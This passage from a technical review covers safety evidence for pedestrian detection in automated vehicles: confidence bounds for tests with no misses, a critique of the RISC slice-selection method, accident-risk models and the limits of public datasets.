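A model that misses nobody in a test may still have a weakness, because the test may have been too small. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of seeing no miss among n independent people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n.

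For 300 people this is 1%. The last two columns of the table show how many pedestrians someone would have to label in ordinary recordings to find that many members of a rare slice.

| People in the slice, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate | Labels needed if the slice is 1% of pedestrians | Labels needed if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
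| 300 | 1.0% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 million | 30 million |

The public datasets are far too small to show that a rare slice is free of weaknesses. The 70,000 training images of BDD100k show 86,047 people, so a slice with 0.1% of them has 86 members, and detecting all 86 would still be compatible with a true miss rate of 3.4%. For the roughly 70 children in Li and colleagues' night images, the corresponding rate is 4%, and for all 234 individually outlined people in RailSem19, even before dividing them into slices, it is 1.3%. The datasets can still reveal a large weakness, as they did for occlusion and for children.

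Salay and colleagues calculate the upper limit differently, and their formula breaks down for a perfect result. They add a margin to the measured miss rate m:

margin = 2.58 × √(m(1 − m) / N),

where N is the number of test images and 2.58 corresponds to 99% confidence. With 3 misses in 300 images, the margin is 1.5 percentage points and the upper limit 2.5%. With no misses, the margin is zero whatever the size of the test. They consider the formula usable above 30 images, so 31 images without a miss would "prove" a miss rate of zero. The true limit is about 9%, even at the lower confidence of 95%. The direct calculation avoids the problem and is just as easy.

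The 300 people must also be independent cases, so repeated appearances of one person in consecutive video frames don't count separately. If the 300 cases are 15 people who each appear in 20 frames, the limit may be closer to 18% than to 1%.

The calculation also holds only if the tester fixed the detector's confidence threshold beforehand, since a low enough threshold would make the detector report people everywhere and miss nobody. If a safety case relies on limits for 20 slices, each slice needs about 600 people without a miss, instead of 300, for all the limits to hold together with 95% confidence. One miss among 300 people raises a slice's limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and getting back to 1% takes about 470 people in total with no second miss.

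Staged scenes and targeted searches can supply enough examples of a rare slice without 300,000 labels. This is valid because the safety argument is split by condition, so the error rate in a slice and the slice's frequency can be estimated separately. A developer can measure the error rate on 300 partly hidden people filmed for the purpose, and estimate from ordinary traffic how often such people appear. Salay and colleagues suggest using weather records to estimate how often rain and sunlight occur. The staged people still have to resemble those in real traffic, and 300 runs with the same three actors in the same coats would not represent them.

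In the earlier example, the rare slice needs fewer test encounters than the common one. The limit for people in full view by day is 0.2 late detections in 10,000 encounters, and showing that the system meets it takes 150,000 encounters without a failure. For partly hidden people at night, the limit with the lidar is 20 in 10,000, which takes only 1,500 encounters. But meeting those 1,500 by chance would take 15 million hours of driving.

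Trains require even more testing. To stay within the hazard rate that Gleirscher and colleagues consider tolerable for their freight train, the system may miss only about 1.2 hazards in a million. Testing this directly would take 2.5 million cases without a miss, or more than 3,400 years of operation for one train at the assumed two cases a day. Testing each of the system's six channels separately requires far fewer cases, since 75 obstacles without a miss are enough to support the assumed miss rate of 4% per channel, but the safety case then depends on the channels failing independently.

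### RISC: choosing which images to check

Few developers can check every rare condition with hundreds of people, so they must decide which to check first. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) presents a procedure for deciding this, called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC). Hüger, who works at Volkswagen's software company Cariad, tried it on 1,000 front-camera images of driving scenes from the Zenseact Open Dataset.

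The first step is a list of dangerous conditions. Hüger had a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, propose slices for pedestrian detection in German cities, then reviewed the proposals and kept those that simple programs can recognise. He dropped a slice for people at crosswalks because no available signal identified it reliably. Each remaining slice i received a weight:

weight ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability.

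Severity is how bad the consequences of a miss would be, exposure is how common the condition is, and detectability is how easy the condition is for the model. Overreliance is the danger that good average results lead people to trust the model too much. The values are engineering judgements, not measurements.

An image's score is the sum of the weights of its slices, with an optional extra term for signs such as low detector confidence. An image with a small person, a crowd, and a person close to a vehicle scores 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.23 = 0.46, the highest score in the data. RISC then selects the highest-scoring images, in this case 200 of the 1,000. The table compares them with 200 random images.

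| Slice | Weight | All 1,000 images | Random 200 | 200 chosen by RISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person close to a vehicle (stands in for occlusion) | 0.23 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 61.0% |
| Night | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant person | 0.15 | 24.9% | 23.5% | 83.0% |
| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Blur | 0.05 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

Some of the weights are hard to justify. Hüger explains the low weights for glare and blur by their rarity in the 1,000 images, but night was rarer than either and has the second-highest weight. A condition's frequency in a sample of 1,000 images is also a poor guide to how often a car will encounter it.

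The main result is that 98.5% of the images selected with RISC were "critical failures", compared with 34.0% of those selected at random. An image counts as a critical failure if the detector missed at least one person in it and the image belongs to at least one of the six slices.

Most of the rise comes from the second half of that definition. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belong to no slice, so they don't count even if the detector misses people in them. With only 366 eligible images, a random selection would score at most 36.6% on average. RISC filled all 200 of its places with eligible images, which alone raises the maximum possible score by a factor of 2.7. The reported score rose by a factor of 2.9. If the random selection contained the expected 73 eligible images, the detector missed someone in 68 of them (93%), compared with 197 of the 200 (98.5%) that RISC chose. The improvement that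 does not follow from the definition is therefore probably closer to 5 points than to 64.

Even this comparison is not very informative, because the detector, a very small model called YOLOv8n, missed about 95% of the labelled pedestrians in the random images. At that rate, nearly any image with several people contains a miss. A second score in the paper, which weights each failure by the image's risk score, rises from 7.56% to 27.81%, but RISC used the same risk score to select the images.

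A more serious problem for a safety case is that RISC relies on the detector's own output to recognise small people, crowds and people near vehicles. If the detector misses the only pedestrian in a bright, sharp image, the image gets a score of zero. RISC doesn't select it, and the evaluation wouldn't count it as a critical failure even if RISC did. The procedure therefore tends to overlook scenes in which the detector misses every pedestrian, which are the most dangerous. The results are consistent with this. The detector missed a smaller share of the people in the selected images (87.3%) than in the random images (95.5%), although the selected images were supposed to be harder. Hüger attributes the difference partly to the selection of images in which the detector had found at least one person, and warns against reading the figures as estimates of robustness.

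A fairer test would count every selected image in which the detector missed a person near the car's path, whether or not the image belongs to a slice. Developers could also tag the slices with a different and much stronger model, or with human labels where they exist.

In the last step of RISC, which is more useful than the selection, the tester reports every result and states which slices the test barely covered. Here the selection contains two night images and none with glare, so the results provide no evidence about either condition. Hüger doesn't set a minimum number for a slice to count as covered. The calculation for perfect results could supply one, because a claim of at most 1% misses in a slice needs at least 300 independent people in it.

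### From a missed pedestrian to an accident

The published results on weak slices are mostly miss rates for single images, but a car that misses a pedestrian in one image may detect the same person a tenth of a second later. Salay and colleagues therefore define dangerous errors as patterns over time, such as missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of the images. How often such a pattern occurs depends on what causes the errors. Salay and colleagues contrast rain, which disturbs each measurement separately, with an oncoming car whose reflective surface causes the same error every time.

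A weak slice whose errors have a lasting cause can be far more dangerous than one with the same miss rate whose errors are independent from image to image. For example, a detector might miss 30% of the people in a slice in any one image. If the misses are independent, it misses the same person ten times in a row with a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If the cause is a dark coat or a parked van, it may miss the same 30% of people in all ten images. The slice search methods described earlier cannot distinguish the two cases, because they search tables in which every object is a separate row. Testers would have to follow each person through a video and record how long the detector misses them.

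Popov and colleagues, from City St George's, University of London, and Intel, model the other steps that lead to an accident. Their model has eight states, which combine the car's location (open road or intersection), its speed (fast or slow), and whether it is braking for a hazard. They take the rates at which cars change between these states from human driving data. When a hazard appears, the car either overlooks it, with a fixed probability, or detects it after a short delay, and then may or may not avoid a crash.

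When the probability of overlooking a hazard was 1 in 1,000, the chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours of driving was 0.1%, and the chance of a minor one was 0.12%. When the probability was 1 in 10,000, both chances were about a tenth as high. The paper describes even 1 in 1,000 as very optimistic for real perception systems.

These results depend on an assumption about how often an overlooked hazard ends in a crash. A car that has to brake for a hazard ten times an hour and overlooks 1 in 1,000 of them will overlook 91 hazards in 9,100 hours. A total accident risk of 0.22% then means that only about one overlooked hazard in 40,000 leads to an accident. That rate may be reasonable when a car ahead slows down a little and speeds up again, but it is much too low when a child runs into the road. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that some of these rates may be impossible to measure accurately,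 and they vary them to find out which ones matter.

The model is more useful for comparing situations. At the same probability of overlooking a hazard, serious accidents were more common on open roads, while minor accidents at low speed were more common at intersections. The paper concludes that developers should improve perception first for fast driving on open roads and last for slow driving there. A safety case for pedestrian detection can't adopt this order, because the model considers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles and treats every accident below 15 metres per second (54 km/h) as minor. A pedestrian hit at 50 km/h can easily die, and most pedestrians are in places where cars drive at that speed or slower.

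The driving policy, the part that decides how to react, was also a weak point. When Popov and colleagues assumed perfect perception but let the policy fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵, the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours exceeded 3%. Perception and policy failures are hard to compare directly, but a safety case that covers only perception leaves out a large part of the risk.

Another approach includes the consequences of errors in the perception score. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, which first appeared in 2020, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) predict how the car and everything around it will move for slightly longer than the car needs to brake to a stop. An object is relevant if it comes too close within that time. At 50 km/h and a braking rate of 7 m/s², the prediction covers 2.2 seconds. If rain halves the braking rate, it covers 4.4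 seconds, and more people become relevant. If the detector misses a relevant object, the researchers estimate the speed of the impact and multiply the image's score by 0.9 if the impact would do almost no harm, 0.75 for likely minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death.

This corrects the fault that Feifel and colleagues found in the usual pedestrian scores, which count distant people on the pavement as much as somebody in front of the car. The factors are a matter of judgement, however, and a single score for the whole test set still does not show which people the detector misses. A tester could find out by calculating the score separately for each slice, but slices of relevant people would be smaller than slices of all people, so the test would need even more data.

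### Public test data and conditions nobody listed

Most of the findings on Cityscapes, BDD100k and RailSem19 concern published research models, but a manufacturer will use a different model, camera and route. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that results on general datasets are unlikely to support claims about a specific application, because the data probably don't represent the application's surroundings. One of its example claims is therefore limited to a single city, stating that the system recognises 95% of the traffic lights in Vitoria, with 60% confidence.

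A heavy-occlusion miss rate of 33% on CityPersons can show that a particular car's safety case should cover occluded people, but it can't replace test results for that car. Different detectors tend to share weaknesses, above all on occluded people, so a new one will probably have trouble with many of the same scenes. An assessor can therefore reasonably ask a manufacturer for test results on occluded people without any evidence about that manufacturer's model, and treat missing results as a gap. However, a public model's good performance in some condition is no evidence that the product will also perform well in it.

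A second objection is that nobody can list every relevant condition in advance. ISCaP partly addresses this by assigning everything that fits no other condition to a nominal condition. If a random sample of real traffic contains people in fancy dress, they count towards the nominal error rate even though no one thought of them. But an unlisted condition can be both rare and important. If it occurs in one encounter in 1,000 and the car then fails half the time, it adds 5 late detections per 10,000 encounters, five times the limit for the whole system in the earlier example. A tester would need about 6,000 random encounters for a 95% chance of seeing even one such failure, and one failure would hardly be enough to identify the condition.

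A safety case needs a random sample as well as targeted ones. Targeted samples measure known weaknesses efficiently, but only a random sample gives unlisted conditions a chance to appear. A procedure that tests only listed risks, as RISC does when used alone, has no check for unlisted ones. Hüger suggests adding random controls in future versions.

Salay and colleagues mention a way to estimate the risk from whole situations that the hazard analysis overlooked. A list of crash types from the US road safety agency NHTSA covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles, and developers could base their estimate on the other 0.6%. Salay and colleagues note that this assumes automated vehicles crash in the same ways as human drivers. A vehicle whose perception model has a systematic weakness may crash in other ways. For example, two of the cars in the IIHS tests apparently failed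 to detect a person because of reflective strips on the person's clothes, a mistake few human drivers would make.

Manufacturers will discover some conditions only after the vehicle is in use. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause that covers monitoring vehicles in the field and evaluating the problems that appear. Each new weakness can change a row in the argument, and so can a change in exposure, such as a new bus stop that brings many more people out from behind parked vehicles. But the manufacturer has to be able to find the relevant incidents. Tesla could not give NHTSA a complete count of crashes in poor visibility, and without such a count nobody can check whether the error rate assumed for fog or glare was right.
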